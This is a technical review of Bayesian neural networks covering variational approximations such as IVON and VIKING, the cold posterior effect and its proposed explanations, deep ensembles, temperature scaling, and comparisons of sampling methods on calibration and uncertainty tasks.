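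*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) uses IVON to fine-tune language models through small adapters, and *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses it to add exploration to reinforcement learning. Both papers tune $\lambda$ to control how much the outputs vary, since a smaller value gives noisier weights and more varied outputs. When $\lambda$ is tuned this way, the Gaussian no longer approximates the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

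IVON removes the optimisation problem but still treats weights as independent. Odgers and colleagues used it to train the wide network whose error bars were too broad in their experiment. IVON can also be unstable. *Direct Message Approximation*, a 2026 paper on another inference method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network of only 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings.

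### Putting the correlations back

A common compromise adds a few correlated directions to the diagonal, giving the covariance $VV^\top + D$ with a narrow matrix $V$ and a diagonal matrix $D$. *Batch, match, and patch* (2024) credits Tomczak and colleagues with studying this for Bayesian networks in 2020. Storage grows only in proportion to the number of weights, but Harvey and colleagues proved that in linear regression this Gaussian still overestimates the variance on the training inputs. In the example with 1,024 weights, adding ten correlated directions in the form they analyse lowers the variance along the data only from 0.99 to 0.98. The exact covariance there is the prior covariance with most of the variance removed along one direction, but $VV^\top$ can only add variance to $D$. If the covariance is low-rank with almost no diagonal part, the Gaussian instead underestimates the variance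 and the model overfits when the ELBO also sets the noise level.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two narrow matrices and gives the entries of $A$ and $B$ independent Gaussians. Weights that share entries of $A$ or $B$ are then correlated. For a 512 by 512 weight matrix, with ten columns each in $A$ and $B$, the approximation needs about 20,000 numbers instead of the 524,000 for an ordinary mean-field Gaussian, but it rules out every weight matrix of rank above ten.

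Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, build the approximation around the directions that the data leave undetermined. They use only two variances. One applies to the directions in weight space that leave the loss on every training example unchanged to first order, and the other applies to all the remaining directions:

$$\Sigma = \sigma_{\text{ker}}^2\, P + \sigma_{\text{im}}^2\,(I - P),$$

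where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the undetermined directions. For the linear example with 1,024 weights, $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2 = 1/11$ give the exact posterior covariance. In a real network the data determine some directions much better than others, so a single $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2$ is crude.

The matrix $P$ is far too large to store, and it changes whenever the mean weights change. VIKING therefore draws random noise and projects it onto the undetermined directions for one small batch of examples at a time, carrying part of the result over to the next step. It trains the mean weights and the two variances together on the ELBO. The sampled weights go through the real network during training, so training can reduce $\sigma_{\text{ker}}$ if a large value harms the fit, as the straight Laplace draws did in the product network.

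Fadel and colleagues compared methods on a small ResNet with about 220,000 weights trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 82.4 | 0.536 |
| IVON | 83.5 | 0.817 |
| SWAG | 86.5 | 0.445 |
| VIKING | 87.7 | 0.407 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.4 | 0.406 |

VIKING was clearly better than IVON here but no better than the much simpler last-layer Laplace approximation. On house numbers, VIKING had the best accuracy and NLL. A larger network with 21.7 million weights, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, reached 88.7% accuracy with VIKING and 87.6% with IVON, though IVON was slightly better calibrated.

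Some of the calibration figures in the paper can't be right. It reports an ECE of 0.70 for last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10, but with the reported accuracy of 89% and average confidence of 94%, the ECE can't be above about 0.16. The IVON results also differ sharply from those of Shen and colleagues, who found that IVON had a much better NLL than ordinary training on the same data set. The two studies used different networks and settings, and Fadel and colleagues describe mean-field methods as sensitive to such choices. In their runs, IVON gave nearly the same variance to every weight, which suggests that it had learned little about which weights the data determine.

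The two papers also report different results for IVON on unfamiliar inputs. In a small example from Shen and colleagues, IVON is suitably uncertain between clusters. On a sine curve with ten data points, Fadel and colleagues found IVON's uncertainty uninformative, while VIKING's grew near the edge of the data and beyond. VIKING requires more computation because every projection takes several extra backward passes through the network. Fadel and colleagues limit this by using one draw per training step and only a few passes per projection.

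## Why do artificially sharpened posteriors often predict better?

Mean-field Gaussians tend to be too wide on familiar inputs, so narrowing them can improve their predictions. Narrowing also often helps samplers that don't assume a Gaussian shape, which is harder to explain. If the prior and likelihood are right and the posterior is exact, no other distribution over the weights should predict better on average. When a sharper one does, at least one of these conditions fails, and researchers have disagreed since 2020 about which.

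### Two ways to cool a posterior

The temperature $T$ sets the amount of sharpening. A cold posterior is the posterior raised to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. Some researchers cool only the likelihood. At $T = 0.1$, cooling either the likelihood or the whole posterior is equivalent to counting every training example ten times. Cooling the whole posterior also raises the prior to the tenth power, which divides a Gaussian prior's variance by ten.

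The one-weight model with a single label of 2 at $x = 1$ shows the difference.

| Version | Effective prior variance | Effective noise variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole posterior cooled, $T = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood cooled, $T = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.09 |

Cooling the whole posterior concentrates probability around its peak without moving the peak. Cooling only the likelihood also moves the peak towards weights that fit the data better. In regression with Gaussian noise, cooling the likelihood is equivalent to assuming a smaller noise variance, which is an ordinary modelling choice. A classifier has no noise variance to reduce, so there the temperature seems more like an ad hoc adjustment.

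Variational inference can also sharpen the posterior, by giving the penalty for moving away from the prior a weight $\lambda$ below 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, showed that this approximates a posterior in which temperature $\lambda$ applies only to the likelihood. They found published values of $\lambda$ from 1/2 down to 0.00001.

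### The size of the effect

Wenzel and colleagues named the improvement the cold posterior effect and measured it on two networks, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a network that classifies IMDB film reviews. Their sampler trains with small batches and momentum, and adds random noise at every step. The variance of the noise is proportional to $T$, so at $T = 0$ the sampler becomes ordinary training. Unlike HMC, it has no accept-or-reject test. On CIFAR-10 it made 1,500 passes through the data and kept 27 networks.

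At $T = 1$, the averaged predictions of these networks were 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained and tuned in the ordinary way. Temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and NLL, and cooling also improved the Brier score and ECE. Even at $T = 0.0001$, the averaged predictions beat the single network. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also listed four earlier sampling papers that had used temperatures below 1, two of them by accident, and knew of no published Bayesian network that worked well at $T = 1$.

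They first suspected the sampler, so they tested it on data generated by a small network with weights drawn from the prior, where $T = 1$ must be best on average. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC on this data, and both did best at $T = 1$. On the real data, changing the batch size didn't remove the advantage of cooling. Extrapolating to infinitely many samples only lowered the NLL at $T = 1$ to 0.34, still worse than with cooling.

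Wenzel and colleagues then examined the prior. They drew untrained ResNet-20s from a standard Gaussian prior and averaged each network's predicted class probabilities over all the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network gave most of its probability to the same few classes whatever the image showed. Different networks favoured different classes, so the average over 100 networks was nearly even across classes. This prior therefore puts most of its probability on networks that give almost all photographs the same few labels. Scaling the weights to layer width, as initialisers do, didn't help. The cold posterior effect appeared at every prior variance they tried, and in fully connected networks it grew with depth and width. They concluded that the prior was implicated but perhaps not the only cause.

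### Augmented images soften the likelihood

The CIFAR-10 runs used data augmentation, randomly flipping and shifting the training images. Izmailov and colleagues reran the published code with and without augmentation, and with either batch normalisation or filter response normalisation. Only the latter treats each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T = 1$ (%) | Accuracy, $T = 0.1$ (%) | NLL, $T = 1$ | NLL, $T = 0.1$ |
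|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5 | 91.1 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5 | 89.6 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9 | 85.2 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3 | 80.8 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it. Wenzel and colleagues had already tried the setting in the last row, where cooling to about $T = 0.02$ raised accuracy from 87.1% to 87.8% and left the NLL unchanged. They called this result slightly inconclusive and relied more on the film reviews, which involved no augmentation. But Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% on the reviews at $T = 1$, where Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81%. In their own HMC runs on the reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood of six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, although colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE.

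*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) explains why augmentation has this effect. At each step the sampler uses one randomly altered copy of an image, so over many steps it averages the log likelihood over the copies. With $K$ copies, each copy's likelihood is raised to the power $1/K$, which corresponds to a temperature of $K$. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.6 for its mirror image. The sampler then uses a likelihood of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} = 0.73$, whereas two separate labelled photographs would give $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Cooling the likelihood to $T = 1/2$ turns the 0.73 into 0.54.

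That correction goes too far because nobody labelled the mirror image separately. If the two copies were identical, $T = 1/2$ would count one label twice. The right temperature therefore depends on how closely the network's outputs for the copies are related. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves that cooling approximates the correct posterior, which accounts for the correlation between copies, and matches it exactly in simplified settings.

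The sampler's likelihood also isn't a proper probability, since its values for the two classes in the example, 0.73 and 0.20, don't add up to 1. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, corrected this by averaging the network's outputs over the copies before comparing them with the label. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.75 here, and with a small fixed set of copies they could compute the likelihood exactly. Cooling still improved the predictions, so the improper likelihood can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that the corrected likelihood penalizes a poor fit to the copies about as lightly as the original. The penalty, $-\log$ of the likelihood, is 0.29 for the corrected version, 0.31 for the original and 0.62 for two separate photographs.

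### Labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the usual classification likelihood exaggerates label noise even without augmentation. Suppose all possible sets of class probabilities for a training image are equally likely before we see its label. With $C$ classes, one label raises the expected probability of the correct class to only $2/(C+1)$, which is about 2% for 100 classes. Cooling the likelihood to $T = 0.01$ counts the label 100 times and raises this to 50.5%. A real network's prior doesn't make all class probabilities equally likely, so these figures are only a guide. But standard benchmarks contain very few wrong labels, so a model should be almost certain about their training labels.

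Their "noisy Dirichlet" model encodes this belief directly by keeping the ordinary likelihood and adding a prior that favours class probabilities near 0 or 1 on the training images. In the 100-class example, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 also gives 50.5%. They tested a Gaussian approximation of this model on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. The ordinary likelihood was most accurate at $T = 0.001$, while the new model was about equally accurate at every temperature, including 1.

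Laurence Aitchison proposed a related explanation, which Kapoor and colleagues summarise. Benchmark datasets often include only images that several people labelled the same way. If three people independently chose the same label, the probability of all three labels is the cube of the probability of one, so 0.8 becomes 0.51 and the correct temperature for the likelihood is 1/3. Aitchison also found that cooling helps less when the labels are noisy. But a temperature of 0.001 would require a thousand agreeing people per image, so curation can explain only part of the cooling used in practice. The rows without augmentation in the table above use the same curated labels, and cooling made those predictions worse.

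Researchers disagree about whether a cold likelihood is legitimate. Wenzel and colleagues object that its class probabilities don't add up to 1. With two classes at 0.6 and 0.4, $T = 1/2$ squares the probabilities to 0.36 and 0.16, which total 0.52. The missing 0.48 can be assigned to an extra class that never occurs. Wenzel and colleagues reject this as non-Bayesian, while Kapoor and colleagues find it acceptable.

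A little algebra gives a less artificial reading. If $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$ and $y$ is the label,

$$p_y^{1/T} = \frac{p_y^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}} \times \sum_k p_k^{1/T}.$$

The fraction is a valid likelihood. The sum doesn't depend on the label, so it can count as part of the prior. It equals 0.52 in the example but 0.98 for a network that gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so it favours networks that are confident about the training images. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* proves more generally that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, both of which depend on $T$.

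### Is the default prior to blame?

Wenzel and colleagues' experiment with untrained networks suggested that the default prior is bad, and a second experiment supports this. A bad prior should do more harm when the training set is smaller, because the prior then counts for more relative to the data. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci and others observed a stronger cold posterior effect on smaller training sets. They also reported that curation, data augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect alone.

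Better priors, however, haven't reliably removed the cold posterior effect. Heavy-tailed priors weakened it in the fully connected networks of Fortuin and others, but it was already small there. Kapoor and colleagues put it at about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on FashionMNIST. In a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the spatially correlated prior improved performance but also enlarged the effect, because cooling helped the better prior more. So a best temperature closer to 1 is not a reliable sign of a better prior.

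Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tested whether sharpened posteriors predict better because they are more confident. They used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation and first varied the scale of the ordinary Gaussian prior. A wider prior made untrained networks more confident but had almost no effect on confidence after training. At $T = 1$ the trained networks were unsure at every scale. With cooling, a prior whose networks started near 10% confidence, the lowest possible with ten classes, could lead to 99% on the training images. The predictions of untrained networks are therefore a poor guide to a prior's effect after training, which weakens the evidence drawn from them.

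They then added a prior on the predictions for the training images, starting from the Dirichlet prior behind the noisy Dirichlet model. Used directly on a network, that prior gives an invalid posterior, because its density grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided this with their Gaussian approximation, which, as Marek and colleagues show, changes the likelihood as well as the prior. Their own "DirClip" prior changes only the prior by putting a floor under each log probability:

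$$\log p(\hat{y}) = \sum_k (\alpha - 1)\max(\log \hat{y}_k,\, v) + \text{constant},$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $v$ is, for example, −10. An $\alpha$ of 1 gives a flat prior, and smaller values favour predictions in which some classes have tiny probabilities.

With the temperature left at 1, lowering $\alpha$ raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as good as a cold posterior. But below $\alpha = 0.8$, networks that started from random weights fell to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The prior rewards certainty about any class, so it can push an untrained network further towards a wrong answer. Marek and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly. The test likelihood was also poor when they averaged only a few samples.

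The Dirichlet prior favors small class probabilities, even in predictions that are not confident. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and three classes, an almost exact tie between two classes gets about 300 times the density of a prediction with 99% on one class, because the third class in the tie has a probability of only 0.00002%. Marek and colleagues therefore tried a prior proportional to the largest class probability raised to the power $1/T - 1$. Multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives the cold likelihood wherever the network's top class is correct.

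This prior can't be used in practice because samplers get stuck. With two classes, $T = 0.1$, and a network that gives the correct class a probability $p$ below one half, prior times likelihood is $(1-p)^9\,p$. This peaks at 0.039 when $p = 0.1$ and falls to 0.001 at $p = 0.5$, so a sampler that starts with $p$ below one half has to cross that dip to reach the correct answer. The cold likelihood, $p^{10}$, has no dip because it increases with $p$ throughout. Marek and colleagues conclude that cooling isn't necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10 but remains the practical choice.

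### Some approximations need more cooling than others

Even if the model is right, cooling can help correct a poor approximation, such as a mean-field Gaussian that is too wide. Small-batch samplers may have the same fault. Izmailov and colleagues point out that large steps and batch noise tend to spread the samples more widely than the posterior. A lower temperature would offset this extra spread.

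Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximation methods on convolutional networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation. They combined each method with Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors, except where the Laplace-approximation software couldn't compute a prior's curvature. They cooled the whole posterior from $T = 1$ down to $10^{-7}$. For every combination, they searched a small grid of learning rates, schedules and batch sizes, kept the setting with the best validation accuracy, and averaged three runs with different random seeds.

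Four of the methods train a group of networks together and push them apart so that they spread over the posterior. In Stein variational gradient descent, each network follows an average of the whole group's gradients, while in Wasserstein gradient descent, each network follows its own gradient. Both have a function-space version, which pushes the networks' outputs apart instead of their weights.

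| Methods | Approximation | Effect of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Mean-field Gaussian | Large improvement |
| Linearised Laplace | Gaussian at the MAP estimate, with diagonal curvature | Varied |
| Stein and Wasserstein gradient descent | Group of networks, weights pushed apart | Small |
| Function-space versions of both | Group of networks, outputs pushed apart | Somewhat larger |

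For each method and dataset, the curves for the four priors nearly coincided, even though the priors have very different tails. The largest visible difference between priors was for Wasserstein gradient descent on FashionMNIST, and it was much smaller than the differences between methods. The mean-field methods were the weakest overall, even at their best temperatures. Linearised Laplace had a good NLL but a poor ECE. The groups of networks often matched or beat ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues recommend Wasserstein gradient descent or its function-space version, at a low temperature.

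All seven methods approximated the same posterior for a given dataset, prior and temperature, so the differences between them must come from the approximations. The experiments used no augmentation, so it can't explain the large effect for mean-field methods. The flat curves for the groups of networks are harder to interpret, because cooling doesn't move the peaks of the posterior, and a few networks that each sit near a peak already resemble a very cold posterior. Their good results at $T = 1$ may therefore be weak evidence of how the exact posterior would predict.

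The finding about priors is also limited, because Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale of each prior and tested no structured, function-space or learned priors. Daxberger and others found that diagonal curvature gives a weak form of the Laplace approximation. Choosing settings by accuracy can harm the other scores, and Cheng and colleagues blame it for a spike in the NLL and ECE of linearised Laplace. They present their small search as typical of practical use, but a larger one might change the ranking of the methods.

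### What a best temperature below 1 reveals about the prior

These explanations are compatible, because each describes a way to fit the training data too loosely. Augmentation weakens the evidence from the labels, the usual likelihood allows for label noise that isn't there, a narrow prior restricts the weights, and a mean-field Gaussian ignores correlations between weights that keep the outputs stable. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* shows that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits. It is less clear how much each explanation contributes. Arbel and colleagues still considered the effect incompletely explained in 2023, while Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of it to augmentation and the classification likelihood. Evidence from accurate sampling supports Sommer and Rügamer's view for image classifiers, but not for mean-field methods,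 where the approximation is a major cause.

A best temperature below 1 is therefore good evidence of underfitting but weak evidence against the prior. The case against the prior is stronger if the effect persists with accurate sampling and no data augmentation, and disappears when only the prior is changed. Even then, the likelihood could be wrong, because a prior that favours confident predictions changes the posterior in nearly the same way as sharpening the likelihood. The success of DirClip, a prior of this kind, doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

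Even when the best temperature is 1, the prior may still be poor. HMC at $T = 1$ predicted very well on clean images and badly on corrupted ones, because the default prior still controlled the weights that the data had left undetermined. On noisy MNIST digits, Izmailov and colleagues closed the gap to ordinary training by cooling to $T = 0.001$, but not by changing the prior's scale. The two-weight model whose second input was always 0 in training shows how cooling can help. Its output variance at $(0, 3)$ was 9. Cooling the whole posterior to 0.001 cuts this to 0.009, because it narrows the prior as well. Cooling only the likelihood counts the data more heavily, but it leaves the variance at 9 because the data contain no information about the second weight.

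## Do better posteriors give better calibration in use?

Better approximations to the posterior usually raise the likelihood of test labels, but their effect on calibration varies. On inputs that resemble the training data, a one-parameter correction fitted after training can remove most of a network's average overconfidence. Averaging over weights helps more on unfamiliar inputs, because networks that agree on the training data often disagree there. Training a few networks from different random starts provides most of that benefit. Sampling weights around each of those networks adds less and takes far more computation at prediction time.

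### Why a few trained networks do so well

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017. Part of the ensembles' gain over a single network comes from averaging forecasts and does not depend on Bayes' rule. Because NLL penalizes confident mistakes so heavily, an averaged forecast never has a worse NLL than the average NLL of the individual forecasts. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their NLLs are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, while the averaged forecast of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69. The gain grows as the networks disagree more, and networks trained from different random starts disagree because they end at different peaks of the posterior.

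Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treat averaging the forecasts of an ensemble's members as Bayesian. The predictive distribution is an integral over the posterior, and any method can evaluate the integrand at only a limited number of weight settings. Settings from different peaks tend to compute different functions, so a few of them can approximate the integral better than many settings around one peak. In the earlier example of a unit that computes $(x+b)^2$, about half the members of an ensemble would end near $b = 1$ and half near $b = -1$, so the ensemble would reproduce both peaks of the exact forecast. Izmailov and colleagues found that the forecasts of deep ensembles were about as close to HMC's as those of a standard small-batch sampler.

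In other models an ensemble is a very poor approximation. The one-weight model's posterior has a single peak, so every member ends at the MAP estimate of 1, and the ensemble's predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ is 1 instead of 51. An ensemble also weights each peak by how often training ends there, which need not match the peak's posterior probability. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* argues that deep ensembles in effect assume that future data will only repeat the existing observations. It instead trains each member on data simulated by augmentation, and reports better forecasts on images.

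The missing width helps on corrupted images, as the earlier comparison with HMC showed. The main drawback is that five members need five times the memory of one network and five times the computation, both in training and for every prediction.

### One parameter fitted after training

Guo and colleagues, who measured how overconfident deep networks can be, recommended a much cheaper remedy called temperature scaling. A classifier computes one number $z_k$ for each class before converting these numbers to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all of them by the same positive number $T$:

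$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Temperature scaling uses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled examples. It changes the outputs of a trained network, whereas cooling a posterior changes the distribution over the network's weights.

The overconfident classifier from the first section assigned probability 0.9 to every choice and was right 70 times out of 100. Its two outputs differ by $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. Dividing both by $T = 2.6$ shrinks the difference to 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The ECE drops from 0.20 to 0 and the NLL from 0.76 to 0.61. Accuracy stays at 70% because dividing by a positive number never changes which class has the highest probability.

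With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the inputs by confidence either, so the AUROC for flagging out-of-distribution inputs and the list of cases a model would pass to a human first stay the same. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. The correction also depends on the held-out examples. If the same classifier later sees blurred pictures and is right on only 50 out of 100 while its raw confidence is still 0.9, the corrected forecast is still 0.7, which is 0.2 too high.

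Averaging several networks can create a need for the correction. Suppose three two-class classifiers each assign 0.8 to their choice and are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. All three agree in 52% of cases, with an averaged confidence of 0.8. In the other 48%, one disagrees and the averaged confidence is 0.6. The mean confidence is 0.70, but the majority is right 90% of the time. The ensemble therefore has an ECE of 0.19, this time from underconfidence, even though each network is perfectly calibrated.

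Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice. It may still explain why Shen and colleagues found a mixture of five IVON runs more accurate than a single run but less well calibrated. Fitting $T$ to the averaged forecast would give a value below 1 and correct this. Comparisons of calibration are therefore hard to interpret unless every method gets this correction.

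### Sampling against ensembles and Gaussians

The most favourable recent evidence for better posteriors is Sommer and Rügamer's table comparing sampling with simpler methods. They advocate sampling, and the two image experiments with deep ensembles come from a paper they co-wrote. Higher values are better for accuracy, log predictive density and AUROC, and lower values are better for the other measures.

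| Network | Weights sampled | Test | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.90 (deep ensemble) | 0.91 |
| | | | Log predictive density | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Ten ImageNet classes | Accuracy | 0.77 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| | | | Log predictive density | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
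| | | | Adaptive calibration error | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 218 million | Unfamiliar language | AUROC | 0.80 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.95 |
| | | Familiar text | Loss | 4.20 | 4.40 |

Weight averaging uses a single network whose weights are the average of weights recorded late in training. Adaptive calibration error is like ECE but puts the same number of predictions in each bin.

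The ResNet-18 study, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, separates the effect of sampling from the effect of training several networks. Its new sampler is pSMILE, and cSGLD is an older sampler that raises and lowers its step size in cycles.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 85.4 | −0.44 |
| Laplace approximation | 89.2 | −0.45 |
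| IVON | 87.4 | −1.62 |
| One cSGLD chain | 88.4 | −0.36 |
| One pSMILE chain | 88.6 | −0.35 |
| Deep ensemble of 8 | 90.0 | −0.30 |
| 8 cSGLD chains | 91.4 | −0.26 |
| 8 pSMILE chains | 91.4 | −0.26 |

An ensemble of eight ordinary networks beat a single chain with 100 samples on both measures. Sampling from eight starts was about 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the ensemble. The new sampler was no better than the old one here. The study's tables don't include ECE, so they don't show how much of the gain would have been matched by temperature scaling.

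Sommer and Rügamer write that sampling also beat Laplace and variational inference on these measures, but the single Laplace approximation was slightly more accurate than any single chain. Both Gaussian methods may have been run with poor settings. The Laplace approximation used the software introduced in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024), which had no Kronecker-factored version, so a Gaussian over all 11 million weights must have been diagonal. The variational method, IVON, had a log predictive density of −1.62, not far above the −2.30 of random guessing, although the network was right 87% of the time. Shen and colleagues got a far better likelihood from IVON on the same images with a much smaller network.

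The vision transformer's result comes from the best of four step sizes, 0.15, which gave a log predictive density of −0.77. A step size of 0.10 gave −0.89, and 0.20 gave −1.06, worse than the deep ensemble's −0.99. The other samplers in the study were also sensitive to step size, and cSGLD diverged when its peak step size was too large.

The network with 73 million weights comes from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024). Its sampler multiplies the posterior by a Gaussian centred on a trained solution, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for each weight, so it samples only near that solution. On pictures of clothing, photographs of brown-haired and blonde people, and chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, this improved accuracy slightly over ensembles of the same size and improved calibration more clearly. On the clothing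 pictures, it also beat two samplers designed to explore the whole posterior.

Comparing the sampler with an ensemble of the same size favors the sampler. Each of the sampler's members took 20 passes through the data to train and another 40 to sample, so the same number of passes could have trained an ensemble three times as large. Sommer and Rügamer do give an example with matched budgets, a small regression problem where one chain with 1,000 samples performed as well as an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to run. But that network had three hidden layers of 16 units, or about 700 weights. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025), one of the studies behind the claim that sampling now takes about as much time as training, also used networks of this size unless otherwise stated.

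*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* gives the cleanest comparison between an ensemble and parallel chains, using a film-review classifier with 2.7 million weights. The software runs both with the same code, because removing the random noise from the chains turns them into a deep ensemble. The noise improved the test loss, and lowering the temperature towards zero worsened it. The paper also observes that the noise becomes very small when the training set is large, so ordinary ensembles are then already close to sampling. This holds only for directions in weight space that the data inform.

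### What the samples cost

Using the samples is now harder than generating them. Sampling took about 10% longer than the preceding training for the ResNet-18, and about 2.6 times as long for a small language model. Eight chains with 100 samples each produce 800 networks, which take about 36 gigabytes to store at four bytes per weight, compared with 0.36 gigabytes for an ensemble of eight. Every forecast needs 800 passes instead of eight.

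Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge this problem and estimate that predictions from current sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from an ordinary network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They recommend storing all the samples and then condensing them into a small, informative set, but they describe this as a direction for research. They also argue that organisations able to train a model as large as GPT-5 can store several copies of it. Running the copies is a bigger problem than storing them, however, because a model that answers millions of requests a day would have to run every copy for each request.

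They also argue that sampling should focus on networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of weights. That range is reasonable for image classifiers and scientific models.

### Rejecting, detecting and choosing examples

A second group, with no stake in sampling, compared many more methods on the tasks people want uncertainty estimates for. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Python package of the same name and uses it to test ensembles, Bayesian methods, calibration methods and others.

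In selective prediction, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet could decline to classify the images it was least certain about, and the score was its average accuracy on the rest. An ordinary single network did very well, and only a few methods beat it. Those methods all used a good ensemble, and it mattered less whether they averaged its forecasts or kept them as a set of possible forecasts. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, were consistently worse than the ordinary network.

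The ranking changed for out-of-distribution detection, where the network had to separate ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures and of plant and animal species. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed the single network. This would be expected if disagreement between networks is informative mainly far from the training data. A single network's confidence predicts its mistakes well on familiar images, but the network may be just as confident about an unfamiliar kind of image.

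The evidence for Bayesian methods was weakest in active learning. On two tabular data sets, a small network started with 1,000 labelled examples and gained 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. No uncertainty method beat the ordinary network with margin sampling, which selects the examples whose two most probable classes have the closest probabilities. Most didn't even beat the ordinary network with randomly chosen examples. The strongest were calibration methods, which don't represent model uncertainty.

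On CIFAR-10, ensembles performed best, but mostly because they are better classifiers. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched an ordinary network that used margin sampling. A single network with a variational posterior over only its last layer came close to the ensembles. On both kinds of data, total uncertainty was at least as good as model uncertainty for choosing examples, although only model uncertainty shrinks with more data. Hofman and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where a new label is useful. They also warn that poor estimates of model uncertainty may explain the result, and that rankings can change between data sets.

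Their package also includes conformal prediction, another method that takes little compute and is applied after training. It returns a set of possible labels instead of a probability, and uses held-out examples to make the set large enough to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs no posterior, but new inputs must resemble the held-out ones. On images of mouse bone that several people had labelled, one version reached 90.0% coverage with an average of 1.46 labels per set. However, the set included at least 90% of the labellers' votes for only 74% of the images. Like calibration, coverage can be right on average but wrong for many individual inputs.

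### Approximate posteriors that forget

All the classifier comparisons above, except active learning, used a fixed training set. Exact posteriors also have properties that matter when data arrive over time. Updating on one half of the data and then the other gives the same posterior as updating on all of it at once, whichever half comes first. If we draw the next label from the model's own forecast and update on it, the forecast for a later label may change, but its average over the possible draws stays the same.

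In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested common approximations on synthetic regression problems and image classification. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and a small-batch sampler all failed to update consistently. They also forgot old data when new data arrived in sequence, and their forecasts broke the coherence that Bayes' rule guarantees.

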